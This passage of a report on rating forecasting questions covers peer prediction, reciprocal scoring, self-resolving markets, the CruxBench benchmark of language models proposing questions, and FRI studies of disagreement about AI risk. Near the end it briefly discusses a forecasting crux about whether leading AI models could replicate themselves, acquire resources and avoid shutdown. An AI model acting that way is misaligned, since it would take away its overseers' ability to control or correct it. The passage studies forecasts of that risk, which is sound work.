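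Another way to get the odds is to pay someone else to estimate them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A judge estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant earns the logarithm of the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one. The judge earns a logarithmic score, and everyone being honest is again an equilibrium.

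### Paying for information across many questions

Kong and Schoenebeck's own method drops the predictions and looks at many similar questions together. It pays Ines the mutual information between her reports and Tom's, which measures how much each set of reports reveals about the other:

Σ P(a, b) × log₂[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where a is her report, b is his, and the sum covers every combination. Of 100 questions, Ines and Tom would both call 8 valuable and 68 poor, and each would call 12 valuable that the other called poor. This gives 0.040 bits. If Ines hid half of her "valuable" verdicts to avoid standing out, the figure would fall to 0.017 bits. If she called everything poor, it would be zero.

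The method works because rewriting a report can remove information about Tom's impressions but can't add any. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, with enough similar questions, honesty maximises an evaluator's expected pay whatever the others do, and any departure from it lowers everyone's expected pay. The one unavoidable exception is that evaluators earn exactly as much if they all swap the labels, saying "poor" for valuable and "valuable" for poor, though a sponsor would notice this quickly. The sponsor doesn't need to know the odds beforehand.

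The proof assumes that evaluators see only their impression of a question's worth, but they also see its length, its topic and its first word. If half the questions are long, and Ines and Tom both call exactly those valuable, their mutual information is 1 bit, 25 times what honest work would earn. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) illustrates this well-known problem with graders who base their marks on an essay's first word. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, add that peer prediction can break down when people choose what to learn, and that every such mechanism they know of has dishonest equilibria.

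The number of questions is a further obstacle. Shannon's mutual information, used above, can't be estimated without bias from any fixed number of them. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, work out what can. With three or fewer questions, no measure works except one that always pays zero. With four or five questions and two possible reports, exactly one does, apart from changes of scale. It is called determinant mutual information, and for Ines and Tom it equals

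(0.08 × 0.68 − 0.12 × 0.12)² = 0.0016.

Hiding half of her "valuable" verdicts would cut this to a quarter. Other measures become available with six or more questions. If the number of questions can vary at random, one measure needs fewer than three on average.

Four questions are enough to give Ines an incentive to report honestly, but too few to pay her sensibly. Even with the least noisy estimator, she would receive nothing 96% of the time, and about half of the remaining payments would be negative. A sponsor should therefore use this approach on a first round with dozens or hundreds of candidate questions rather than on a shortlist.

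### Bonuses, cut-offs and rankings

Sponsors often pay a bonus to evaluators who score above some level, because this is cheaper than paying everyone in proportion to their score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that such bonuses can undo the guarantees, which concern only the average score. One mechanism in the paper, the peer truth serum, pays more for a match on a rare answer. For Ines, a match on "valuable" would pay $5 and a match on "poor" $1.25. Answering honestly earns her $1.25 per question on average, compared with $1.00 for calling everything valuable. But it gives her only an 8% chance of the top score on a question, compared with 20% for calling everything valuable. If the sponsor pays a bonus only for top scores, she does better by calling every question valuable without reading it.

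Converting each score into a chance of winning a fixed prize restores the incentive to be honest, but it makes pay depend more on luck. Zhang and his co-authors propose a better method for two-category reports, called enforced agreement. The sponsor fixes how many questions each evaluator must call valuable, say 20 out of 100. If Ines marks only 10, the sponsor picks 10 of her other verdicts at random and switches them to valuable. She therefore gains nothing by replacing her unusual judgements with the majority answer, and paying for agreement is safe as long as the evaluators' impressions are positively correlated. With more than two categories, honesty still gives the best average score but may not give the best chance of a bonus.

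The two categories cause trouble because an evaluator's impression is much richer than "valuable" or "poor". Frongillo and his co-authors study people who form an impression on a continuous scale and then report whether it is above a cut-off. In their example, each impression is the sum of a shared component and personal noise, both drawn from a standard bell curve, and people are paid by output agreement. With a cut-off of 0.1, a person whose impression is 0.11 should report "high", but sees only a 48% chance that a peer will do the same, so reporting "low" pays better. As people near the line switch, the effective cut-off rises to 0.13, then to 0.16, until everyone reports "low".

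Better mechanisms, including determinant mutual information, have stable cut-offs. In many cases, though, there is only one, and it depends on how impressions are distributed, not on the sponsor's instructions. A sponsor that wants evaluators to mark only the best tenth of questions may find that they mark a very different share. Frongillo and his co-authors recover some control by collecting answers in three or more categories and then combining the categories into two.

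Asking for a ranking may suit the sponsor better, since the sponsor mainly needs to know which questions to investigate first. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Yu (2026) proposes paying each person for the number of pairs that they and a randomly chosen peer put in the same order. Under a broad class of models, honest ranking gives the best chance of reaching any given score, so it would remain the best strategy if the sponsor paid a bonus only for reaching a threshold score. Evaluators can rank just part of the list or name just their top few. The standard models in this class assume that each person's ranking is a noisy version of a shared order, which looks doubtful when two camps disagree about what matters. Two evaluators could also get the maximum score by both copying the order in which the sponsor listed the questions.

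### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring relies on choosing evaluators well, whereas the designs so far try to reward honesty no matter who the evaluators are. The sponsor recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster for a forecast close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to be careful, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer.

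*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested part of this idea with 1,284 online participants, who in June 2021 forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first competed for prizes based on accuracy. The second competed for the same prizes, but the researchers told them that the winners would be those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third could win only by lottery. The table shows median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better. The first measure uses each person's central estimate, and the second uses five points of their probability distribution.

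| Group | People | Central estimate | Full distribution | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored on accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the central estimate, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on accuracy (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the lottery. On the full distribution, it did slightly worse than scoring on accuracy (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that people put as much effort into predicting a competent panel's forecasts as into predicting real outcomes. But the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the rewards for reciprocal scoring still depended indirectly on the truth. When the outcome will never be known, each team can only try to match the other's forecasts.

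The second study removed the anchor for most of its questions. Two teams of a dozen strong forecasters spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 estimating American COVID-19 deaths, both as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. But agreement did not guarantee accuracy, and reciprocal scoring pays both teams in full even if they make the same mistake. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, while the actual figures were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021.

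Forecasters can also reach an equilibrium without doing serious work. Karger and his co-authors imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium. If everybody knows that one of the three always does the serious work, and that serious work leads to the same answer, only 500 million remains an equilibrium. Sponsors can move closer to this condition by choosing people who value their reputations and by requiring visible contributions to team discussions. The researchers suggest keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams to make it harder for friends to coordinate across teams.

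In 2022, Karger and colleagues proposed extending the method to questions. Teams would first practise on games such as Battleship, where a computer can calculate the ideal question. They would then design sets of forecasting questions, and a separate team of accurate forecasters would try to predict each design. Teams could also predict which questions others would judge most informative, and learn within days how well they did.

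The conditional trees study suggests that it would be difficult to pay evaluators for predicting another team's ratings. Colleagues predicted the experts' ratings badly, and the superforecasters' quick ratings barely predicted their own careful ones. If evaluators can't predict their own later ratings, payments for predicting another team's will mostly reflect noise. It would be safer to apply reciprocal scoring to the conditional probabilities than to the ratings.

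### What happens to an unusual judgement

Evaluators who report probabilities still have an incentive to match the consensus they expect. In the running example, suppose Ines has noticed a connection that others will probably miss. She forecasts U at 60% after a Yes and 20% after a No, but expects the other team's medians to be 35% and about 28%. Reciprocal scoring pays her to report those medians instead, which cuts the question's VOI from 0.097 bits to 0.003. The sponsor would then discard the question without anyone having a reason to object.

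Karger and his co-authors discuss a similar case, in which a forecaster has read an important article in a little-known language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it, so the forecaster should use it. The argument depends heavily on the 10%. If each person's chance is 1%, there is a 60% chance that they all miss it. Anyone who does find it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. Large teams therefore protect obscure facts better than they protect original insights, which are what a good proposer is likely to offer.

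Letting evaluators see one another's forecasts helps, because Ines could then move the forecast that everyone else starts from. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that does this and never needs the true outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee, and the final forecast r determines everyone else's pay. A trader who moves the forecast from q₀ to q earns

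r × log₂(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is the accuracy gain from an earlier section, with the final forecast in place of the truth. If Ines moves the forecast from 30% to 60% and it ends at 55%, she earns 0.19 bits. If later traders take it back to 30%, she loses 0.27 bits.

Honest reporting depends on the gap between Ines and the final trader. Traders earn more when confident forecasts agree than when uncertain ones do, so a trader just before the end could gain by exaggerating and pulling the last forecast along. If the final trader couldn't see earlier reports, traders would instead hedge towards the prior. Both effects become too small to be worth exploiting if enough independent information arrives between a trader's forecast and the final one. Srinivasan and his co-authors prove that honesty is then a strict equilibrium. Everyone repeating the same forecast is also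 an equilibrium, but traders earn nothing from it because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

The proof assumes that traders are rational and indifferent to risk, share a common prior, and have information that is independent once the truth is known. Traders who have all read the same misleading report violate the last condition, and the final forecast will repeat the error in the earlier ones. The market may also require many traders. For evaluators as well informed as Ines and Tom, the theorem guarantees honesty if at least 23 others trade after each trader who is paid by score. Fewer might be enough in practice, but a sponsor that wanted 40 scored traders and this guarantee would need about 63 traders on average for a single question.

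Srinivasan and his co-authors call for experiments, and the existing evidence is no substitute for them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which its organisers settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but its traders had believed that the replication results would determine their pay. According to the review, a market known to settle on its own price probably wouldn't work as well, because the price wouldn't be tied to any fundamental value.

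A cheaper way to protect unusual judgements is to ask evaluators separately what they believe and what they expect others to say, as Camara and colleagues do in their market-research design. Participants first predict the average value that people will place on a new product, and earn money for accuracy. They then state their own value under rules that make honesty worthwhile, because they may have to buy the product. Paying for accurate predictions gives people a reason to study the product without rewarding them for stating a value close to the average.

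A sponsor rating questions has nothing to sell, but it can copy the division by paying evaluators for predicting the panel's average conditional forecasts and collecting their own forecasts separately for a flat fee. Ines would then predict a panel average of 35% after a Yes and give 60% as her own forecast. The flat fee gives her no financial reason to be honest or careful about the 60%, so the sponsor should mix in questions on which U resolves within months and pay evaluators a proper score for their own forecasts on those, without saying which they are. When an evaluator who does well on them reports a large gap between their own forecast and the one they predict for the panel, the sponsor should ask for the reason before it drops the question.

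## Rating questions by how market prices move

If people are already betting on U, the sponsor may not need to pay evaluators. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if U happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 30 cents, a trader who gives U a 40% chance will buy and push the price up, while one who gives it 20% will sell and push it down. Most people therefore read a price of 30 cents as a shared forecast of 30%. If the price rises to 60 cents when the answer to Q comes out, the KL divergence of that move is 0.277 bits, the same as if a panel had reported 30% and then 60%. Traders also have a reason to be careful even if the sponsor doesn't pay them, because they have their own money on U.

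*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test how well language models propose questions. It took prices from Polymarket, a large real-money platform, where the median price had a Brier score of 0.116 on the events in the study. The best model tested scored 0.195 when forecasting the same events. The prices also behaved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, in that at every price level the average price after an answer was within one percentage point of the average before it.

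### How CruxBench works

Dai and colleagues call a proposed question a crux if its answer should change the forecast of U, whether or not two parties disagree about the question. They scored the models in five steps.

1. They started with 108,101 Polymarket markets and removed those on sports, cryptocurrency and weather, along with any that were short-lived, thinly traded or practically settled. After they kept one market per event, 293 ultimate questions remained.
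2. For each one, they picked a window of up to 30 days at random. Every model read the same news articles, at most ten, from before the window and proposed one yes-or-no question that would resolve within it. The instructions ruled out repeating U with an earlier deadline.
3. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the news for the answer and for the time when the evidence became public. Another model checked the times. A question that Claude Sonnet 4.6 could not resolve scored zero, so vagueness brought no advantage.
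4. They took U's average price over the 24 hours before that time and the 24 hours after it, giving less weight to prices with little trading behind them, and calculated the KL divergence between the two averages.
5. They averaged the results over all 293 questions to get the model's score.

The last step is necessary because each question gets only one answer. In the running example, Q has a VOI of 0.097 bits, but the observed price move would be worth 0.277 bits after a Yes or 0.037 bits after a No. To work out the VOI from prices, the sponsor would also need the price that would have followed the other answer and the probability of each answer, neither of which is observable. Over many questions, Yes and No answers occur about as often as their probabilities imply, so the average of the observed moves approaches the average VOI. Price moves can therefore show that a proposer's questions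 are good on average, but not which ones were good.

The table gives the scores with two other measures of the same price moves. The random-timing row shows the average over every hour in the window, which is what a question would earn if its answer arrived at a random moment. The hindsight row uses the hour with the largest move.

| Proposer | KL divergence (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) | Average price change (points) |
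|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.011 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.014 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.007 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.011 | 1.9 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Hindsight maximum | 0.129 | 0.199 | 13.1 |

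Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing, and the tests were not corrected for comparing eight models. Even the best model's advantage over a random hour was less than one point of price movement. One reason is that 64% of the questions resolved as No because the event hadn't happened by the deadline, which rarely surprises traders. The hindsight maximum is not a realistic target, since the largest move in a month may come from noise or from an event nobody could have foreseen.

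KL divergence and entropy reduction have equal averages in theory, but 293 questions are too few for the averages to match in practice. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks last by KL divergence but fourth by entropy reduction, ahead of GPT-5.4. Dai and colleagues prefer KL divergence partly because it is usually less noisy when price moves are small.

### Do better scores mean better questions?

The scores correlate strongly (r = 0.90) with the Epoch Capability Index, which combines the results of over 50 other benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the correlation is based on eight models, and the weaker ones also had earlier training cutoffs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data ended in September 2021, four years before the earliest window, and ten news articles can't cover those four years. Dai and colleagues did not test the stronger models released since. Their ultimate questions had all resolved by March 2026,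 so a newer model's training data might include the answers.

A more direct check is whether the questions help someone else forecast. Dai and colleagues gave three smaller models the news articles and asked for a probability of U, then asked again after adding a proposed question and its eventual answer. With questions from Claude Opus 4.6, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Questions from all eight proposing models improved the score, and higher-scoring proposers tended to help more (r = 0.65). With only eight proposers, that correlation is not statistically significant in a standard two-sided test.

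Another of their checks is less favourable. Across all the resolvable questions, the answer was Yes 32.4% of the time when U happened and 29.5% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 11 or 12 percentage points for each of the top three models, but none of these gaps was statistically significant on its own. The check is somewhat unfair because it penalises proposers for questions where a Yes made U less likely, even though such questions can be very informative.

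Good questions may improve forecasts even before anyone has the answers. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a model break each of 500 forecasting questions into three to five smaller ones, and research and forecast those before forecasting the original. The Brier score on the original questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Some of the gain may come from the extra research rather than the choice of questions.

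### Automatic resolution

CruxBench needed answers to 2,344 proposed questions, almost none of which had their own market. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, an expert with AI assistance took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question carefully. At that rate, resolving CruxBench's questions would have taken more than 500 hours of expert time, so a scheme of this size depends on automatic resolution.

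The error rates are already tolerable for a benchmark. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents draft 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles. Other agents removed those that looked trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve, which left 1,499. An expert checked 100 of these and found that the automatic resolver had got four wrong. Three of the 100 should have been annulled, mostly because the specified source didn't publish the data. By comparison, Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. In CruxBench, human checkers agreed with both the answer and the date 92.6% of the time.

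But these errors follow a pattern, because resolvers struggle to use databases that require filling in a form and to show that some obscure event did not happen. The three copies of Gemini 3 Pro that Bosse and colleagues used as their main resolver would not have annulled any questions, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible. Such errors mostly add noise to a benchmark, but if money depends on the result, a proposer can learn which kinds of questions the resolver gets wrong and write more of them. A sponsor should therefore have people check a random sample of questions, plus every question that earns an unusually large payment.

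### The stolen jewels

Resolution criteria matter even when the resolver makes no mistakes. One of the ultimate questions in CruxBench was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by 31 December. On 25 October, French authorities announced the arrest of two suspects, and the price rose from about 24% to about 43%. Five models had proposed slightly different versions of a question about whether there would be an arrest, and each version scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek V3.1's question was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and the question scored 0.002 bits. Questions from two other models were about whether a jewel would be recovered or offered for sale. Neither happened by the deadline, and each question scored 0.0002 bits.

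The arrest question thus earned about sixty times as much as the nearly identical question that also required charges. A forecaster would probably have given similar conditional forecasts for both on 21 October, when the window opened. Conditional forecasts measure what an answer would add to what people know today, but a price move captures only what the answer adds to what traders know just before it arrives. The move therefore leaves out anything that leaked earlier or that traders could infer from an earlier step.

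A proposer whose reward depends on price moves should therefore write criteria that the first public evidence will satisfy. Extra conditions such as formal charges or official confirmation may make a question easier to resolve, but they also delay the answer until it is no longer news. The sponsor could instead measure the price change over a longer period, such as from the day of submission, but that change would reflect more unrelated news. Small differences in wording are common. When two models proposed nearly identical questions with a numerical threshold, they chose different thresholds 84% of the time.

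Criteria can also be too loose. Another market was on whether NewJeans, a Korean pop group in a legal dispute with its record label, would perform again in 2025. The price jumped on 12 November when the group announced its return. Three models had asked about concerts or other specific group activities, none of which happened by the deadline, and their questions scored 0.0007 bits. Llama 3.3 70B had asked only whether the members would make a public statement about their plans. The announcement counted as one, so the question scored 0.502 bits, as much as any other. But it would also have resolved as Yes if the group had said it would never perform again. Traders learned from the content of the announcement and would have learned very little from the Yes alone.

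### When the score becomes a payment

Suppose a sponsor pays $10,000 per bit of price movement. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 would earn an average of $160 per question and GPT-3.5 Turbo $90. A proposer with no insight, whose questions resolve at random moments, would still earn $70, or 44% of the best model's pay.

Volatile markets would pay more. For small moves, the KL divergence is approximately

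(p′ − p)² / (1.39 × p(1 − p)),

so a market whose price moves twice as far in a day pays four times as much. If proposers can choose among several ultimate questions, they will crowd into the ones with the most volatile prices, where the sponsor pays for news that would have arrived anyway.

An obvious correction is to pay proposers only for the excess over random timing in the same market and window. Claude Opus 4.6 would then earn $90 per question and GPT-3.5 Turbo $20, and a volatile market would no longer help, on average, someone with nothing to contribute. But the excess is small compared with the luck involved. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.06 bits per question, so even the best proposer would need nearly 200 questions for an average excess of 0.009 bits to reach twice its standard error.

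The correction also works only if proposers bear their losses. If a market jumps once in 30 days, by an amount worth 0.21 bits, and otherwise stays still, a worthless question that resolves on a random day earns 0.007 bits on average. The correction subtracts this average from every score, so the question has a one-in-30 chance of earning 0.203 bits and otherwise loses 0.007, for an average of zero. If the sponsor waives the losses, the average rises to 0.0068 bits, almost all of what the correction was meant to remove.

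Scheduled news is harder to deal with. A proposer who knows that a court will rule on 14 May can set the deadline of an irrelevant question for that day and collect 0.203 bits when the ruling moves the price. Subtracting the monthly average barely changes this reward. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a question's effect from other news arriving at the same time. A shorter measuring period would exclude some of that news, but their rankings became less stable when the period was only a few hours.

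The sponsor could instead test whether the answer predicts the direction of the move. Before the question resolves, the proposer states how far each answer should shift the price. If the shift stated for the actual answer is d, the sponsor pays

(p′ − p)² − (p′ − p − d)².

This is the score that Karger and colleagues proposed for explanations, with the new price in place of the outcome. If the answer has nothing to do with U, the price does not change on average, and the expected payment for a stated shift of d is −d². The proposer then does best by stating a shift of zero and earning nothing. In the running example, a proposer who correctly states +30 points for a Yes and −10 for a No expects 0.03, which is exactly the question's VOI in squared change. Unrelated news still makes each payment less predictable, but it no longer raises the average. The rule also deals with the NewJeans question,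 because its proposer would have had to predict whether a statement would be good or bad news. The rule is an untested suggestion, and a proposer could still trade in the market to make the prediction come true.

Even a move in the predicted direction may not bring the price closer to the truth. GPT-5.4 had the third-highest score in CruxBench, but its questions improved the other forecasters' Brier scores only modestly and did not help them rank likely events above unlikely ones. Dai and colleagues read its highest-scoring questions and found that many were about announcements or statements of intent rather than actions. Bosse and colleagues similarly noticed that when a large institution announces a plan, it almost never carries it out within three months.

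Paying for the gain in accuracy once U resolves would correct for any overreaction by traders to such announcements. The Louvre arrest question would earn about 0.84 bits if a jewel came back in time and lose about 0.42 if none did. Most markets that are active enough for this method resolve within months, so the sponsor can usually wait for the outcome. Few questions about events decades away have a market with a reliable price. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI?" as an example of a question that can never resolve and excludes it from its rankings.

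### Platforms that pay question creators

Some prediction markets already reward people for writing questions, but the reward depends on how many traders a question attracts, not on how informative it is. According to Manifold's guidance, a market's creator receives 5 mana, the site's play money, for each of the first 50 traders and 1 mana for each additional trader, up to 10,000 traders. A question with 1,000 traders earns 1,200 mana, while one that interests only three specialists earns 15, however informative its answer would be to a sponsor. The guidance is undated, and the rules have changed at least once. According to Mantic's *Bring back the "Subsidized" toggle* (2025), Manifold used to give these bonuses only to markets that met certain criteria. Manifold's FAQ still lists popular markets as a way to earn mana, along with 100 mana a week for creating any market.

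Creators on Manifold also pay a fee, which funds trading in their market. Manifold returns part of it at the end, but returns less the further the probability has moved. A question therefore costs its creator almost nothing if everyone already knows the answer, and the most if traders learn a lot from it. Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?* presents the trader bonus as a way to offset this cost. But the bonus depends on audience size, so it doesn't help the creator of an uncertain question on an obscure subject.

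Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, pays market creators in real money. Since late August 2026, anyone who puts up a large enough deposit has been able to open a market there from templates approved by the validators who run the network. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that the exchange splits trading fees evenly with the creator. On 30 August, traders exchanged $1.63 million and paid $1,422 in fees, so the creators' combined share was about $711.

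The deposit is the more useful part of the scheme for a sponsor to copy. According to CoinMarketCap's *Hyperliquid's HIP-4 Opens Prediction Markets to Permissionless Deployment*, creators must lock up 500,000 of the exchange's HYPE tokens for six months. Validators can vote to confiscate some or all of the tokens if a creator defines a market poorly, settles it wrongly or takes more than a week to settle it. Creators on Manifold also resolve their own markets, but they mainly risk a damaged reputation and being overruled by a moderator. A sponsor that let proposers resolve their own questions would need a rule closer to Hyperliquid's, but with a much smaller deposit so that proposers who aren't wealthy could take part.

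Polymarket doesn't pay question writers. According to Pine Analytics' *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, the platform divides its trading fees among people who offer to trade at posted prices, people who refer new customers, and itself. A Polymarket staff member wrote that user-created markets and creator fees would come "next", in a post quoted in *The Right to Ask a Question* on the blog It's Not Gambling. The blog's author put the chance of user-created markets by the end of 2026 at about 15%, and below 5% in the United States, where exchanges must keep out contracts that are easy to manipulate.

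The same post quotes the writer Scott Alexander's proposal to give creators a percentage of trading volume, which would pay them for whatever people like to bet on. The blog's author points out that bets on whether a public figure will say a particular word attract heavy trading, while markets on useful research barely exist. Dai and colleagues had to remove markets like the word bets before they could find suitable ultimate questions, and the 293 they kept were fewer than 0.3% of those they started with.

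A sponsor whose own U trades too thinly to give a reliable price can now pay to improve that price. Polymarket lets anyone fund rewards for traders who post offers in a chosen market, and DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* gives the example of $100 spread over five days. These rewards improve the measure of what people believe about U, but the sponsor still needs a separate reward for whoever proposes the questions that change those beliefs.

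## Finding the questions on which two sides disagree

A market price or a panel average doesn't show who disagrees with whom. This matters when a sponsor's advisers have split into two camps and the sponsor can't act until it knows which camp is closer to the truth. The question from which every adviser would learn the most may leave the camps as far apart as before.

Suppose the council in the flood example has two advisers. Vera gives a flood a 70% chance and Omar gives it 30%. Two candidate questions are whether the winter will be wet and whether an inspection will find that the town's embankment is weak.

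| | Wet winter? | Weak embankment? |
|---|---|---|
| Vera's probability of a Yes | 50% | 90% |
| Omar's probability of a Yes | 50% | 10% |
| Vera's forecast of a flood after Yes / No | 85% / 55% | 75% / 25% |
| Omar's forecast of a flood after Yes / No | 45% / 15% | 75% / 25% |
| VOI for each adviser (bits) | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Gap between them after either answer | 40 points | 0 points |

The winter question has the higher VOI for both advisers, but they would still be 40 points apart whatever the answer. Answering the embankment question would end their disagreement, because they already agree on what each answer would mean and differ only on what the answer will be.

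### Value of discrimination

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, measure this property with the value of discrimination (VOD), the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink once they learn the answer to Q. Their measure of disagreement adds the KL divergences in both directions. For two forecasts a and b this simplifies to

D(a, b) = (a − b) × log₂[odds of a / odds of b],

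where the odds of a are a/(1 − a). If the two people would hold a₁ and b₁ after a Yes, and a₀ and b₀ after a No, then

VOD = D(a, b) − [c × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − c) × D(a₀, b₀)].

The weight c is a compromise between their two probabilities of a Yes, based on the geometric mean of their odds. In the example it is 50% for both questions. Vera and Omar start with a disagreement of 0.98 bits. The embankment question removes all of it, so its VOD is 0.98 bits, the maximum. The winter question has a VOD of −0.14 bits because the KL divergence for a 40-point gap is larger when one of the forecasts is closer to certainty. Rosenberg and colleagues call a question with a positive VOD a convergent crux and one with a negative VOD a divergent crux.

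If two people give Q the same probability and their forecasts cohere, VOD can't be positive, because KL divergence is jointly convex, meaning the divergence between two averages is never larger than the average of the divergences. A sponsor that wants to bring two camps together can therefore skip any question on which they agree about the chances of each answer, however informative it is.

### Double crux

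People can also look for convergent cruxes in conversation. One procedure for this is double crux, which comes from the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, an American organisation that teaches reasoning skills. Two people who disagree first restate their disagreement precisely enough to agree on what evidence would settle it. Each then looks for cruxes, claims that would change their mind on the main question if they were wrong about them. They compare lists to find a double crux, a claim that is a crux for both and on which they take opposite sides. They then work out how to check that claim, or repeat the procedure on it if they can't.

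Vera and Omar would find the question about the embankment this way, but not the one about the winter, because they don't disagree about the winter. The procedure needs no numbers and little preparation, but it relies on each person honestly reporting what would change their mind. It also works better for people who would reverse a belief than for people who would adjust a probability, and on a subject such as extinction risk, people who change their views almost always adjust a probability.

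### Four months of arguments

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran in 2022, tested whether discussion and incentives could resolve a large disagreement. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists in various threats to humanity worked through four stages over four months. The tournament rewarded them for accurate predictions and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

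Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The median AI specialist gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Ideal reasoners should have moved closer together after sharing their evidence for four months. Karger and colleagues think the pattern fits people who look for confirming evidence when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

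A sponsor that had paid each side for how far it moved the other would have paid almost nothing. It would also have learned little about the quality of the arguments, because the payments would have been small whether the arguments were bad or the evaluators were stubborn. The tournament's incentive was better in one respect, because it rewarded only changes that improved accuracy. But for a question about 2100, nobody can calculate that improvement in time to pay for it.

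### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

FRI then tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would settle their dispute. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about the risk, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

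The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and studied four questions in more depth, with about an hour for each forecast. Nearly all the questions were due to resolve by 2030.

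The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. This small convergence was partly due to outside events, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the political response to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Other adversarial collaborations have also had mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

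The best convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the strongest convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The table shows the median pair, under the aliases Rosenberg and colleagues gave them.

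| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a Yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk after a Yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk after a No | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

With a compromise probability of 22%, the question should remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report that this would reduce the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points, but weighting the gaps in the last column directly gives about 21.7. Either way, the best question available would narrow the gap by only about one point.

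A Yes would push the pair further apart, so the expected narrowing comes entirely from Yael's forecast moving toward Blake's after a No. The narrowing also depends on using the compromise probability of a Yes. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's forecasts after a Yes and after a No average to the current one and Blake's barely move. The 5% is therefore the expected narrowing if Blake's lower estimate of the chance of a Yes deserves as much weight as Yael's.

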